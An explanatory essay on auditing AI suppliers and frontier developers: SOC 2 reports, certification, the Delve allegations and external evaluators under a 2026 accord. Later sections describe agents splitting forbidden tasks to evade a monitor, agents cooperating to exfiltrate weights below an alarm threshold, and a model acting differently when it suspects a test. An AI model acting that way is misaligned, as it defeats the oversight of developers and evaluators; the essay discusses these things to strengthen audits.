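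Back-checks look the most promising for AI security, because they don't require any change in how companies hire assessors. A second team could visit a random fifth of assessed companies, export the list of accounts from the storage system again, and repeat some of the attacks on the same version of the chatbot. If a certifier did 15 bad audits in a year and each had a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one would be back-checked is 1 − 0.8^15, or about 96%. In the earlier example, an accreditation body that watched two audits had only a 19% chance of seeing a bad one.

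The second team should not compete with the first assessor for clients. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges could not audit the type of plant they were checking. The team would also have to arrive quickly, or Pellworth would have to keep a copy of the tested version, because a different result after two updates would not show whether the first assessor was accurate. The experiment also produced tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at other plants after a recent back-check, even where the new system did not apply.

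Liability would make assessors pay for careless work. Edelman suggested that certifiers could face negligence claims over their worst mistakes, and noted that TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. That cover is for failures connected with the management system standard, not for faults in the client's product, so a bank that lost customer data through Pellworth's chatbot might get nothing from it. Wider liability would probably raise fees, and assessors might protect themselves with narrower scopes and longer disclaimers.

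Publishing findings would help customers tell strict assessors from lenient ones. Edelman proposed that certifiers publish the complaints they receive. In security, however, a full list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers, and the largest AI developers negotiate what their evaluators can reveal. It would be much safer to publish only how many applicants each assessor refused and how many had serious faults. If Tarnbrook had refused none of its last 150 applicants and recorded a serious fault in only two, while similar certifiers found serious faults in a tenth of companies, a bank would have good reason to examine Pellworth's certificate more closely. These totals could still mislead. A strict assessor may find few faults because it attracts better clients, and refusals alone don't show that an assessor is strict, since TRUSTe could truthfully report that it turned away 12% of applicants.

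## Reading the report and deciding how far to rely on it

A bank usually can't choose Pellworth's assessor, but it can read the assessor's report. A SOC 2 Type 2 report often runs to dozens of pages and normally has five parts. The accountant's opinion comes first, followed by management's assertion and the company's description of its system. The fourth part lists the controls, with the accountant's tests of each one and the results. The fifth, which some reports omit, contains anything else the company wants readers to know, and the accountant gives no opinion on it.

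Many buyers read only the opinion, but most of the evidence is in the fourth part. A buyer who knows which controls matter can get through that part in about an hour.

### Eight checks, in order

1. **Who signed.** The opinion should have the name of a CPA firm on it. As well as looking up the licence, the bank can call the firm and ask whether it issued this report. It should take the telephone number from the state board's records, because a forger who copies a real firm's name can easily print a false number beside it.

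2. **The type and the period.** If a Type 2 period ended on 30 June and the bank reads the report on 1 September, no outsider has examined the two months in between. Companies often cover such a gap with a "bridge letter", which states that nothing important has changed. Management signs that letter, not the accountant, so the bank is taking the company's word for those months.

3. **The systems and model versions.** The bank should compare the product in its contract with the system in the description, and look for the places where the company trains and stores the model. If the description doesn't mention model versions, the company's release log will show which ones were live during the period. The categories matter too. A report on security alone contains no opinion on privacy.

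4. **The opinion.** An *unqualified* opinion is the favourable kind, although the word may suggest the opposite. It means that the accountant found the description fair and the controls suitably designed and effective, in all material respects. In a *qualified* opinion, the accountant makes an exception for a stated problem. An *adverse* opinion means that the problems are too serious and widespread for that. An accountant who couldn't get enough evidence may *disclaim* an opinion, which means declining to give one. A bank worried about stolen weights might accept a qualification about backups, but it should not assume that an unqualified opinion means no exceptions.

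5. **The tests and exceptions.** For each control the bank cares about, it should find out what the accountant did. "Inquired of management" is weak evidence on its own. Accountants often leave out the number of items they tested when they found no exceptions, so the bank may have to ask. It should also watch for controls that the accountant could not test because nothing triggered them, such as a plan for responding to incidents in a period without any. That is a legitimate result, but it isn't a pass.

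6. **Management's responses.** A good response explains the cause of an exception, the repair and the date of the repair. The accountant has usually not tested the repair, even if the response sits right beside the test results.

7. **Carved-out suppliers.** The bank needs the cloud host's own report for any controls that Pellworth's accountant left to the host.

8. **The customer's own controls.** Accountants call these *complementary user entity controls*. Pellworth might assume, for example, that each bank removes its departing employees from the console that determines which records the chatbot can look up. If the bank never does this, a former employee could change those settings even though every control at Pellworth works. Only the bank can check this one.

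With only an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the bank can do just the first three checks, and the third only roughly. For the rest, it can ask Pellworth for its statement of applicability, which lists the controls Pellworth has adopted and its reasons for leaving out others. The bank can also ask for the certifier's audit report, which includes any nonconformities. Pellworth may agree to share these in confidence, but the certificate doesn't oblige it to.

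A HITRUST letter also leaves out the scores, gaps and corrective action plans. A supplier that offers only the letter may be protecting sensitive details, or it may not want customers to see a low score for access to its models.

The ISO audit may well have been more careful than a hurried SOC 2 examination, but a reader of the SOC 2 report can see what the accountant claims to have done and object if it wasn't enough.

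### One exception and one clean result

Pellworth's new Type 2 report covers 1 January to 30 June 2027 and includes the training environment. The accountant's opinion is unqualified. The bank opens the report on 1 September and finds these entries:

| Control | The accountant's test | Result | Management's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quarterly review of access to the weights | Inspected both reviews and compared the decisions with the storage system's log | One exception: two accounts that the manager rejected on 31 March stayed open until 19 May | Removals now go through a ticket with a two-day deadline |
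| C: filter on incoming messages | Inspected the settings and sent one hostile message on 12 February | No exceptions | None |

The accountant examined both reviews and found one exception, so the 50% failure rate for these six months has no sampling error. But two reviews are far too few to predict how often the control will fail in future, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 99%.

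The bank should be more interested in the seven weeks that the two accounts stayed open. If they belonged to engineers who had moved to another team, and the log shows that nobody used them, the exception probably did no harm. If one belonged to someone who had left for a competitor and used it to copy a large file in April, Pellworth has had a theft. The bank should ask for the log for those weeks. It should also ask for evidence from the next review, due on 30 September, because the accountant has not tested the new ticket procedure.

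Control C has the clean result, but the evidence for it is weaker. The accountant sent a single message, to version eleven of the chatbot. Pellworth released version twelve on 12 March and has kept to its six-week schedule, so the bank is now using version sixteen. The test provides almost no evidence of how well that version and its filter resist an attack. The bank should ask for the results of Pellworth's fixed list of attacks on version sixteen, the date and findings of the last test by people who adapt their attacks, and a history of changes to the filter's settings since February.

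A reader who searched the report for the word "exception" would have spent the whole meeting with Pellworth on control A.

The bank's next step depends on what it uses the chatbot for. If the chatbot only answers general questions about opening hours and fees, the bank can keep using it and give Pellworth two weeks to reply. If the bank was about to connect the chatbot to customers' account records, it should wait for the attack results. If Pellworth has none for version sixteen, the bank could ask permission to send in its own testers. It could also add a contract clause requiring Pellworth to supply test results with every model update.

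### The allegations against Delve

These checks assume that the accountant carried out the tests in the report. In 2026 an anonymous author claimed that accountants had not done so for hundreds of SOC 2 reports.

The claims concern Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar examinations. Two MIT dropouts founded it, and it reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of supplying customers with fake evidence and writing the auditors' conclusions, which audit firms then signed without proper checks. DeepDelver writes as an employee of a company that had used Delve. Delve denies the allegations.

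Some of the facts are undisputed. DeepDelver reproduces an email in which Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, tells customers that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* also confirms that the company provides draft reports for customers to edit, and templates for policies and board minutes. The two sides disagree about who wrote the reports' conclusions and whether anyone tested the controls first.

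The leak contained 575 files, and DeepDelver counted 494 of them as SOC 2 reports. Of these reports, 493 shared individual sentences, such as one about software that scans devices, but the reports as a whole were not necessarily identical. Many were drafts. If all these companies had used the same template to describe their security, the same sentences would appear whether or not an auditor later tested anything.

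The 259 Type 2 files are better evidence. DeepDelver alleges that they all had the same test procedures and results, including for four controls that the auditor supposedly could not test because nothing had triggered them. One of these controls was deleting a customer's data when that customer leaves. According to the files, none of the 259 companies had lost a customer during the period. Even if each company had a 99% chance of keeping all its customers, the chance that all 259 did would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be less than one in 500,000.

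Another of the four was a requirement to hold insurance against cyber incidents. The auditor was recorded as unable to test it because no incidents had occurred. That result doesn't fit the control, because an auditor can check whether a company has insurance by reading the policy. A careful buyer could have noticed this from a single report, without seeing the other 258.

DeepDelver also describes drafts that already contained the auditor's opinion and test results, although the customer had not yet supplied a description, a diagram or a signature. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports allegations that conclusions were written before the observation period ended, and that controls were marked as effective although evidence of access reviews was missing. If the allegations are true, a control like Pellworth's control A could have passed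 without anyone looking at a review.

The leak is strong evidence that a template supplied the conclusions, but weaker evidence about what the auditors did before they signed. An audit firm could start from a template that assumes success and correct it where the evidence is bad, so a draft with favourable results already filled in doesn't prove that nobody did the tests. DeepDelver replies that the final reports matched the drafts, and shows one for a company called Ziina in which the only change was the auditor's digital signature. For one company, that could simply mean that the auditor found nothing wrong. That explanation is much less convincing for 259 companies whose results have the same word missing from the same sentence.

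### Delve's denial and the AICPA's response

Delve replied that it does not issue audit reports, and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions. It attributed the similar wording to standard sets of controls and to templates from the auditors. It said customers can choose their own auditor and are responsible for correcting any policies or minutes they take from a template. The Tech reported that on 3 April the founders called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower".

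Standard controls are a good explanation for similar lists of controls but not for identical results, because 259 companies will not all carry out the same control equally well.

The role of the audit firms is also unclear. DeepDelver claims that nearly all of Delve's recent customers had used one of two firms, Accorp or Gradient, and alleges that both operate from India and have only nominal American addresses. A SOC 2 report must come from a licensed CPA firm, though an auditor's location is not evidence of poor work. Development Corporate, a business website, reports that Accorp has denied any affiliation with Delve, which gives a buyer who holds a report with Accorp's name on it more reason to call the firm.

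The AICPA has responded in a notice on its web page *System and Organization Controls*, saying that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It promises to act against any auditors among its members who broke professional standards, avoided peer review or had no licence, and it can also refer cases to state boards of accountancy. The notice contains no finding against anyone. Because the AICPA's disciplinary powers cover its members, it could more easily discipline the accountants who signed the reports than a software company that did not sign them.

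Delve and the start-up investor Y Combinator have ended their relationship, according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*, and Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed the split. In April, Delve offered all its customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, according to Infinity Compliance. Customers who had already shown their reports to banks and hospitals would have been wise to accept the offer or hire an auditor with no connection to Delve, although the offer is not an admission that the first audits were fake.

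### What happened to AI companies that used Delve

Several of Delve's customers were AI companies. Sherry reported in *The Delve Scandal* that Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x had announced moves to rival platforms. Not all of Delve's customers used the auditors under suspicion. Lovable's SOC 2 report came from Prescient Assurance. DeepDelver treats Prescient as a serious firm, but alleges that Delve either misled it or persuaded it to accept poor evidence.

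Two other Delve customers had security incidents. LiteLLM makes open-source software that connects other programs to AI models. Hackers planted malware in its code soon after the allegations appeared, and the company then told TechCrunch that it was leaving Delve and getting certified again. The second, Context AI, disclosed an incident that led to a data breach at the web-hosting company Vercel, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*.

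The attack on LiteLLM also affected its users. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor, which provides training data to AI developers, had confirmed a major breach that came through LiteLLM. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and people whose data Mercor held filed lawsuits. One lawsuit names Delve and the company behind LiteLLM as defendants alongside Mercor, and refers to the whistleblower's claims. These are one side's allegations, and the court would still have to decide whether Delve's work had anything to do with the breach.

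The incidents are weak evidence against Delve. The company says it has more than 1,700 customers, so if just 1% of them had a serious incident in a year, at least 17 customers would be affected. A genuine examination might not have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. A good assessor would have asked who could publish a new version of the code, much as Pellworth's assessor did with control B, and might have found a weakness. But nobody has shown that such a test was missing at LiteLLM, or that it would have stopped these attackers.

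The lesson applies to customers further down the chain even if Delve did nothing wrong. An AI developer that buys data from Mercor may never have heard of LiteLLM, let alone read its SOC 2 report. The developer can ask Mercor which outside software handles its data and how Mercor checks updates before installing them.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Each sign in the table appears in the allegations against Delve, but each can have a harmless cause. The last column gives ways a buyer might tell whether the cause is harmless.

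| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The report has the same wording as other suppliers' reports | They all use a standard set of controls or the same accountant's template | Compare the test results, not the descriptions of the controls |
| A draft has conclusions in it before the period ends | The firm fills in its template first and corrects it later | Ask the accountant for the dates of the tests |
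| The accountant could not test several controls | The triggering events are rare, and the period was short | Ask the supplier how many incidents it had and how many customers it lost |
| A result does not fit its control | Somebody made a clerical error | Ask the accountant to explain it and correct the report |
| The cover and the opinion seem to come from different audit firms | The firm has merged or changed its name | Search the state board's records and call the firm |
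| The supplier's website lists security measures that are missing from the report | The supplier added them after the period ended | Ask for a record of one of them in use |
| The price was very low or the work very quick | The company is small, its systems are simple, and software collected the evidence | Ask how many hours the accountant spent and on which tests |

One sign alone means little. If a report has three or four, the bank would be right to set it aside until the accountant has answered the bank's questions.

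The price deserves attention because customers knew it from the start. DeepDelver writes that Delve first asked for $15,000, then accepted $6,000 for a SOC 2 report, ISO/IEC 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the two audits had cost nothing, $6,000 would have left only $30 an hour for the penetration testers. DeepDelver says that the penetration test never took place and that Delve described an automated scan as sufficient.

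The author's own company adopted policies that its staff knew were inaccurate, and sent customers security questionnaires with false answers that Delve's software had drawn from those policies. Quite a few buyers accepted the SOC 2 report without looking at it. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't answer them properly.

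Those buyers found the most useful check, which is to ask the supplier for a specific document. A supplier can produce a genuine document quickly if it exists, and the buyer only has to send one email. The bank could ask Pellworth for the signed release form for version fourteen, or the list of accounts from the June review with the names blacked out. If the bank chose the item, and chose a different one each year, it would be harder for Pellworth to prepare a single good example. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the American law firm Jackson Lewis, likewise warns companies against treating a supplier's SOC 2 report as a box to tick.

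### Whether certified companies have fewer breaches

Even a genuine report would be of limited use if certified companies had as many breaches as uncertified ones. Certification schemes publish encouraging figures, but these are hard to interpret.

HITRUST stated in its first Trust Report that 0.64% of the environments it had certified reported a breach in 2022 and 2023. Its 2025 report gave a rate of 0.59% for 2024. If those rates are accurate, very few certified environments reported a breach.

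The figures depend on certified organisations discovering their breaches and reporting them to HITRUST. An organisation may hesitate to report a breach for fear of losing its certificate, and HITRUST has an interest in a low rate. The rate also covers only certified environments, not whole companies. If Pellworth certified only its production environment and someone stole the weights from the training environment, that serious breach would not count towards the rate. Surveys that find much higher rates in the general population often count any attack on any part of a business, so it isn't fair to compare them with HITRUST's rate.

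Insurance claims avoid some of these problems because a company has to report an incident for its insurer to pay. The UK government says that organisations with the controls from Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. These controls include firewalls, prompt updates and malware protection. At the basic level, an assessor reviews a company's answers to a questionnaire. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds technical tests. Claims data still excludes incidents that were too small to report or that the policy did not cover.

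Academic studies of ISO/IEC 27001 have often measured business performance rather than security. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance* (Hsu, Wang and Lu, 2016) and *Information Security and Value Creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022) are two examples. A company can become more profitable after certification because it wins customers who insist on a certificate, even if attackers get in as often as before.

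The main difficulty with all such comparisons is selection. Companies that seek certification may already have been more careful, or have had more money to spend on security. Imagine 1,000 suppliers, half of them careful, with a 2% chance of a breach each year, and half careless, with a 10% chance. If 400 of the careful ones and 100 of the careless ones get certified, and this changes nothing about their security, the expected results are:

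| | Suppliers | Expected breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 500 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Not certified | 500 | 42 | 8.4% |

Certification had no effect on breaches, but it appears to have prevented more than half of them. Selection can also have the opposite effect if careless companies have more reason to want a certificate, as Edelman argued about privacy seals.

This matters more to Pellworth than to the bank. If Pellworth is deciding whether to spend $50,000 on certification or on a better filter, it needs to know whether certification itself reduces breaches, and it can't tell that from the figures above. The bank only wants to pick a safer supplier, so in this example it would do well to prefer certified ones, whatever the reason for their lower rate. But the advantage would shrink if every buyer insisted on a certificate, because careless suppliers would then try harder to get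 one.

A group of large buyers could test whether certification reduces breaches by requiring it from a random half of their uncertified suppliers this year and from the rest two years later. If certification cut the yearly rate of breaches from 4% to 2%, the study would need about 1,100 suppliers in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. A bank with 200 suppliers could not run the study alone, and certificates for AI systems are still so new that even the pooled suppliers of several banks might not include enough companies that run their own models.

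## External auditors for the largest AI developers

Many suppliers, like Pellworth, build their products on a much larger company's model. Six of the largest AI companies have now promised to hire outside auditors. Their leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

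### The four commitments and their dates

The two-page accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which are the most capable ones. It has four parts:

1. The company sets up controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. It should also make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
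3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord included no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

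| By | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its internal safety team, engaged an outside auditor, and published a plan with dates for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards of its own for those controls and held a board committee meeting on compliance (the meeting is an aim, not a promise) |

These measures are all voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

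Stan points out that the auditors have no date by which they must finish. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, receive its first report in 2029 and still have met every deadline. Even a fast auditor would have little to test at first. If a company puts a new control in place on 31 January, an assessor following HITRUST's 90-day rule could not test it until 1 May. A board committee meeting in January can review plans and designs, but not evidence that the new controls worked over time.

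The description of the auditor's job has also changed. In September, the auditor was to assess whether the controls work. In the December statement, the companies agreed to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. If monitoring means watching the models day to day, the auditor becomes one of the controls and will later have to judge its own work. The contract needs to specify which job the auditor has.

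It should also mention model weights. The four parts, as Mascellino describes them, mostly cover what a model can do and whether it misbehaves. An auditor could examine all of that without asking who can copy the weights.

### The auditors named so far

Anthropic named three external evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. It was in early discussions with several others.

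OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests models for deception, while Transluce and Goodfire develop ways to examine what happens inside a model.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named an auditor under the accord by early December. Google does use outside testers, such as Apollo Research, which assessed its Gemini 4 Argon model in October, but testing one model is not the same as auditing the company's controls.

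### The objection from Schellman's chief executive

Avani Desai runs Schellman, the first certifier that ANAB accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the accord encouraging but argues that it leaves a critical gap by not defining who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and customers could not tell which was better.

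She wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She recommends accreditation "where appropriate". Reports should state their scope, limitations and material findings, and the assessor must be free to report findings the developer does not welcome.

Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as Fortune discloses above the article. If the six companies could hire only accredited firms, Schellman would gain business and METR might lose it. Desai also praises the new combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1, a scheme in which Schellman is one of the auditors.

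Two developers can both truthfully say they have "hired an external auditor" even if the audits differ greatly in scope and access. For example, one might let six experts work in its offices for a year with access to internal records, while another might pay a consultancy to interview ten managers over two weeks about a single model.

Accreditation would close only part of this gap. An accredited firm could still accept a narrow scope, and the accreditation body would probably never review that audit. No suitable standard for accrediting these auditors exists yet, either. ISO/IEC 42006 covers audits of management systems, and an auditor can satisfy it without knowing how to detect concealed behavior in a model. Desai concedes that neither technical skill nor assurance experience automatically qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system. Her proposals on disclosure and scope are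 stronger than the case for accreditation because companies could adopt them now.

### What each kind of auditor would miss

Firms such as Schellman and Coalfire know how to check that a list is complete, draw a sample and document an exception. Their professions also have rules on independence. METR and Apollo Research know how models behave and how a test can give the wrong result. Two invented examples show why this difference would matter.

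The first is about the theft of weights. A developer keeps a model in a 1,000-gigabyte file and has an alarm that goes off if any account moves more than 10 gigabytes out of the building in a day. An assurance firm could check the alarm's settings, confirm that it was on all year, and reconcile the list of accounts with the storage system. The firm would be good at finding forgotten service accounts like Pellworth's.

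An audit firm might not ask what happens if the thief is a group of AI agents. One account copying 9 gigabytes a day would need 112 days to take the file, and somebody would probably notice. Twenty agents with an account each could do it in six days. The control would have worked as designed each day, with no exceptions to report. A technical evaluator who had seen agents cooperate would be more likely to spot the flaw in the design, but might never ask whether former engineers can still log in. Neither firm is necessarily good at breaking into data centres, so the developer would also need security testers.

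The second example is a monitor, a program that reads what the company's own AI agents do and alerts staff to anything it finds suspicious. Suppose the agents carried out two million tasks last month, and an assurance firm checked 25 alerts and found that staff had investigated each one promptly. Those alerts would include only behaviour that the monitor noticed. If agents could evade the monitor by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps, the sample would not show it.

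Technical evaluators are good at finding such weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In October, METR reported similar results from three weeks at OpenAI, where a METR employee worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Attacking the monitor may not show whether it covers every task. Suppose the monitor's log contains only 1,920,000 of the two million tasks, because one team moved its agents to new servers. An evaluator could make 300 attacks by the usual route and never learn about the other 80,000 tasks. An assurance firm would find the gap by comparing the number of tasks in the log with the total number run.

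Technical tests are also less reliable because a model may recognise them. Apollo found that Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models, but it also mentioned more often that it might be in a test. At one point it wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in its reasoning. This made Apollo less confident that the improvement was real. Financial auditors have a similar problem with staff who behave well while being watched, but they can check records that the staff wrote before they knew of the audit. Evaluators could likewise check logs of a model's ordinary work if they had access to them.

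Outside technical tests have also been short. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, METR had two weeks to test OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio had eight days to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Such tests resemble a Type 1 report. A developer that also wanted evidence from a whole year could hire technical evaluators and an assurance firm as a joint team, with one of them responsible for making sure that no part of the work is missed.

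### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

The arrangements announced in the autumn allow much longer observation. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The same questions about scope, evidence, payment and publication apply to them as to Pellworth's accountant.

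METR's team has broad access, but six people cannot examine everything at a large company. At OpenAI, each of the four assessors works within an agreed scope. Together they can examine more than one assessor could, but if each studies some aspect of how models behave, all four could leave out how the weights are stored. Readers need to see the four scopes side by side, along with whatever none of them includes.

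Reviews from the same evaluator can rest on very different evidence. METR's October review of Anthropic's claims, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), used only the company's internal version of the report. In an ordinary assessment, this would count as relying on what management had told the assessors. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight".

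Two weeks later, METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the risks of AI that automates AI research. This time it also had extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

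Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version and called it plausible that the factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but without the private data, outsiders could not have known how close the figure was to two.

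Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. An unfavourable report could therefore put more than the evaluation fee at risk, much as Tarnbrook's advisory work would have done. Anthropic admits the problem and says that the money should come from a pool or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

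METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so its funding doesn't depend on pleasing one developer, as long as its donors are independent of the companies it evaluates. However, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that houses some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

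The most serious point is that Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Still, this doesn't support Gyges's conclusion that METR is no check at all. Customers and journalists would notice if Anthropic expelled METR after a critical report. METR (2026) has also already published criticism, finding in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public version.

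Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but did not use it or redact anything. Under the new terms, it has no veto over the embedded team's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require narrow redactions.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That aim is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public with something like a SOC 2 report that has an opinion and only a few of the tests. METR had the right to say that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed important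 evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of material is missing.

OpenAI's four assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. In an earlier case, OpenAI reviewed METR's account of its work on the gpt-oss models. METR (2025) kept its conclusions but removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI regarded as confidential. The comparison would have helped readers see how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice. The contract should also set a maximum delay, because a warning about a model's behaviour is much less useful after six months, when customers may be using the model's successor.

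### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

Several groups have tried to define a proper audit. In January 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of frontier developers, proposed four assurance levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that could withstand deliberate deception by the company. The levels would let a reader distinguish between the two imaginary developers in the discussion of Desai's argument, both of which had hired an auditor. Nobody yet has the tools to audit at the highest level.

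Another proposal, from Aidan Homewood and colleagues in 2025, is for an outside party to review whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In these frameworks, a company states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Such a review could start soon, since the criteria already exist and an assurance firm could do much of the work. However, a developer that had promised very little could easily comply. SOC 2 reports have the same limitation, because the company describes its own controls.

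It also matters whether auditors examine models or companies. METR examined companies as a whole for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone released a new model. That schedule suits a control such as monitoring, which has to work between releases. METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running on their own without permission. The companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose.

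Better technology might reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot involving AVERI and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A tester submits code, both sides approve it and agree who will receive the result, and the code then runs in a sealed part of a computer. The computing overhead was under 5%.

The pilot fell short of its design in two ways. Some of Google's proprietary code remained in the system, so the outsiders could not inspect everything, a limit AVERI knew about and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the record that was supposed to prove the system was genuine, so at a crucial step the auditor still had to trust the company it was auditing. The pilot is a promising first attempt, but its method is not yet suitable for examining a developer that might cheat.

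Laws do little to define who may do this work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to report how far outside evaluators took part in assessing their models, but sets no qualifications for those evaluators. Developers that sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use "adequately qualified" external evaluators for models with the most serious risks, with some exceptions. These evaluators need relevant expertise, suitable information security and an agreement to protect confidential information. One exception covers developers that have searched for a qualified evaluator without finding one, which suggests that the drafters expected a shortage.

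### Whether to accredit these auditors now

The case for accrediting evaluators now is that companies are already signing contracts, and the habits they form may last. Rules on conflicts of interest, records, complaints and the evaluators' own security don't have to wait for better science. Security matters because an evaluator with access to two rival developers holds secrets from both. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had tried in May to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information but calls the incidents near-misses. An accreditation body could check that an evaluator had fixed such weaknesses before the next developer gave it access.

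Accreditation can also start with general rules and become more specific later. ANAB accredited its first certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, the year before ISO/IEC 42006 set out specific requirements for those certifiers.

The argument against accrediting assessors now is that nobody yet knows which methods deserve approval. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the independence of the field. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. If an accreditation body had approved a fixed set of behavioural tests in 2025, it might now be certifying only that models like Argon behave well when they detect a test. Standards also change slowly. The AICPA's proposed new SOC 2 criteria, published this autumn, would not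 become compulsory until the end of 2027.

Accreditation could also shrink a field that is already small. A rule requiring three previous management system audits, as ISO/IEC 42006 does for some auditors, might exclude a researcher who had found flaws in two companies' monitors while admitting an auditor who had never tested one. Accreditation would also come too late for the first deadline. Schellman took nearly eight months to get accredited by ANAB, under a standard that already existed. An evaluator that applied today and took as long would not be accredited until about August 2027.

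Someone would also have to run the scheme, and the obvious candidate in the US government is its AI safety centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the centre's officials, who work for an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House negotiated the accord and wants it to look successful, so it would have a reason to approve auditors who report few problems. An established accreditation body would be more independent of the accord but would know less about frontier models.

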